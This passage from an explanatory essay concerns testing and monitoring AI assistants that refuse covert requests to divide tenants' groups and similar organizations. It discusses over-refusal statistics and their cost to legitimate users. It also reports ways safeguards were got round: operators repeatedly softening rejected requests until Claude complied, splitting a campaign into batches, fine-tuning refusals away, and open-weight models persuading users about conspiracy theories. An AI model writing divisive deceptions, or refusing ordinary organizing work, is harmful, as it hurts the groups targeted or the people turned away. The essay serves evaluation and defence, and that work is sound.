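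Each of the four features has two versions, so combining them gives 16 requests per scenario. These requests are too similar to count as independent tests. To get a margin of error of five percentage points for each combination, testers would need about 385 scenarios, or 6,160 requests. The scenarios should cover unions, parties and student groups as well as tenants, in several countries and languages. Generating the text for *SpecEval* cost only about $60, so the main expense would probably be paying people to check the labels.

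A grader would check whether each answer contains anything the rule forbids, as the landlord's false texts do, and whether it gives the user a usable version of whatever the rule allows, which a flat refusal does not. Testers should report wrongful help and wrongful refusal separately, because averaging them would hide a model that refuses everything. They should also use graders from several developers and have people from both sides of such disputes check a sample.

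Some requests will have no clear answer under the rule. Anthropic has looked for such cases by giving models requests in which two values conflict and scoring how strongly their answers favour each value. When asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less, Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices, while GPT-4.1 emphasized profit. If models or human raters disagree widely about a letter to tenants, the rule may be too vague, and testers should report that instead of counting either answer as a failure.

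The test should then repeat the requests late in long conversations. Chan notes that very long use can weaken a model's safeguards and that ordinary evaluations may miss this. A tester could spend 50 turns having the model work on the landlord's leases and repair notices before asking for the texts. In another version, the landlord could ask for a letter telling the older tenants that the newer ones have settled, and 20 turns later ask for one telling the newer tenants the reverse, so that the model has both letters in its context. In a third, he could respond to each refusal by asking for something slightly milder, as the operators of the Malaysian platform did with Claude.

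Longer conversations won't necessarily make a model more compliant. Kowal and colleagues found that models tried to persuade less often as ten-turn conversations went on, because the discussion drifted off topic. Graders would have to distinguish a model that refuses from one that has lost track of what the user wanted.

Developers should not train the model on the test's scenarios, or its scores will reflect memorization. A good result would show only that the model follows the rule, not whether the letters it agrees to write would split a real tenants' group.

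### A million writing requests

Covert attempts to divide groups are probably a tiny share of what people ask assistants to write, so even a low rate of wrongful refusal can block far more legitimate requests than covert attempts. In an invented example, an assistant receives a million writing requests, of which 0.5 percent are covert attempts to divide a group. If it refuses 90 percent of these and 3 percent of everything else, it blocks 4,500 covert attempts and 29,850 legitimate requests. The same arithmetic applies to any rare kind of misuse.

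| Request | Total | Refused | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert attempt to divide a group | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 |
| Anything else | 995,000 | 29,850 | 965,150 |

Only 13 percent of the 34,350 refusals are correct, so the assistant turns away between six and seven other people for every covert attempt it stops.

The same model would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of permitted and forbidden requests. It would refuse 90 of every 100 forbidden ones and 3 of every 100 permitted ones, so 97 percent of its refusals would be right. Matched requests help testers find out what a model responds to, but testers must also estimate how common each kind of request is to predict what users will experience.

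Catching every covert attempt would raise the share of refusals that are correct only from 13 to 14 percent. Reducing wrongful refusals from 3 to 0.8 percent of legitimate requests would raise it to 36 percent, and reducing them to about 0.45 percent would raise it to half.

These shares don't settle how strict an assistant should be, because the errors do different amounts of harm. A wrongly refused organizer may only have to reword her request, while one of the 500 missed attempts could produce texts for thousands of people. If most of the 29,850 people get a partial answer, such as a usable letter without one doubtful sentence, they lose much less than they would from a flat refusal.

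The 90 percent figure may also be too optimistic, since an operator can try again. If each attempt independently had a 10 percent chance of success, seven attempts would give the operator a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, and 22 would give about a 90 percent chance. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to refuse the same request for the same reason, but operators learn from each refusal what to leave out.

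### What refusals cannot stop

Even a model that applied its rule perfectly would miss campaigns that an operator splits into harmless-looking requests. The Kenyan user who had Claude write tweets in batches of 50, for example, could have asked for one tweet at a time.

Refusals matter even less to people who can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. In a student project from early 2026, Begmuratov used the Attempt to Persuade Eval to test four such models on 100 conspiracy theories, and they tried to persuade the user 85 to 100 percent of the time. The safety training of small models also worked less well in Uzbek, which has relatively little training data.

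Some open-weight models do refuse. Llama 3.1 8B was among the more cautious models on the most harmful topics in the original study. But someone with the weights, the skills and the hardware can train the refusals away. Kowal and colleagues showed that this was possible even for GPT-4o, whose weights are secret, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The extra training cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from between 9 and 39 percent, depending on the type of harm, to 2 percent or less.

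A refusal can still slow down an operator who lacks technical skills, and it keeps the strongest commercial models from writing the most obvious forgeries. Refusals may also help the developer decide which accounts to look at more closely.

### Monitoring accounts

A developer that reviews an account's history can see whether one customer has posed as 30 different neighbours or told two groups of tenants opposite things. The developer can also compare accounts that share a payment card or upload the same list of names.

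Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose a filter flags 90 percent of covert requests and 3 percent of others, and the developer investigates any account with at least 10 flags in 40 requests. A covert operator would average 36 flags and an honest user 1.2. If the filter's errors were independent, fewer than one honest user in four million would reach 10. But the errors would cluster. A tenants' organizer who writes to a different faction every day might trigger the same false alarm every time, so a person should review the account before the developer closes it.

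Monitoring reduces users' privacy, which could seriously harm political organizers. Their conversations may contain members' names, disputes within the group, plans for a strike and notes on who is wavering. To look for patterns across weeks, a company has to store this material or a summary of it, which employees could misuse, hackers could steal and a government could demand. An organizer asking how to calm a quarrel may type in the kind of information that the FBI needed informers and wiretaps to collect.

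Users who know about the monitoring may also stop asking for help. A union might avoid commercial assistants, while the employer's consultant, who has less to fear from a government or a leak, keeps using them. Monitoring meant to protect collective action could then put organizers at a disadvantage.

A company can reduce these drawbacks by using software to look for narrow signs of misuse, such as many invented senders, and letting staff read conversations only when several signs appear together. It can quickly delete the records of accounts that don't meet this threshold, tell users in general terms what it looks for, and let them appeal. Chan recommends that developers also report how well released models follow their specifications, using methods that protect privacy. Such reports could give rates of wrongful help and wrongful refusal without publishing anyone's letters.

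However, shorter storage periods make slow campaigns harder to find, and operators can spread their work across several companies or switch to an open-weight model. Monitoring therefore covers ordinary customers much more completely than it covers the most determined operators.
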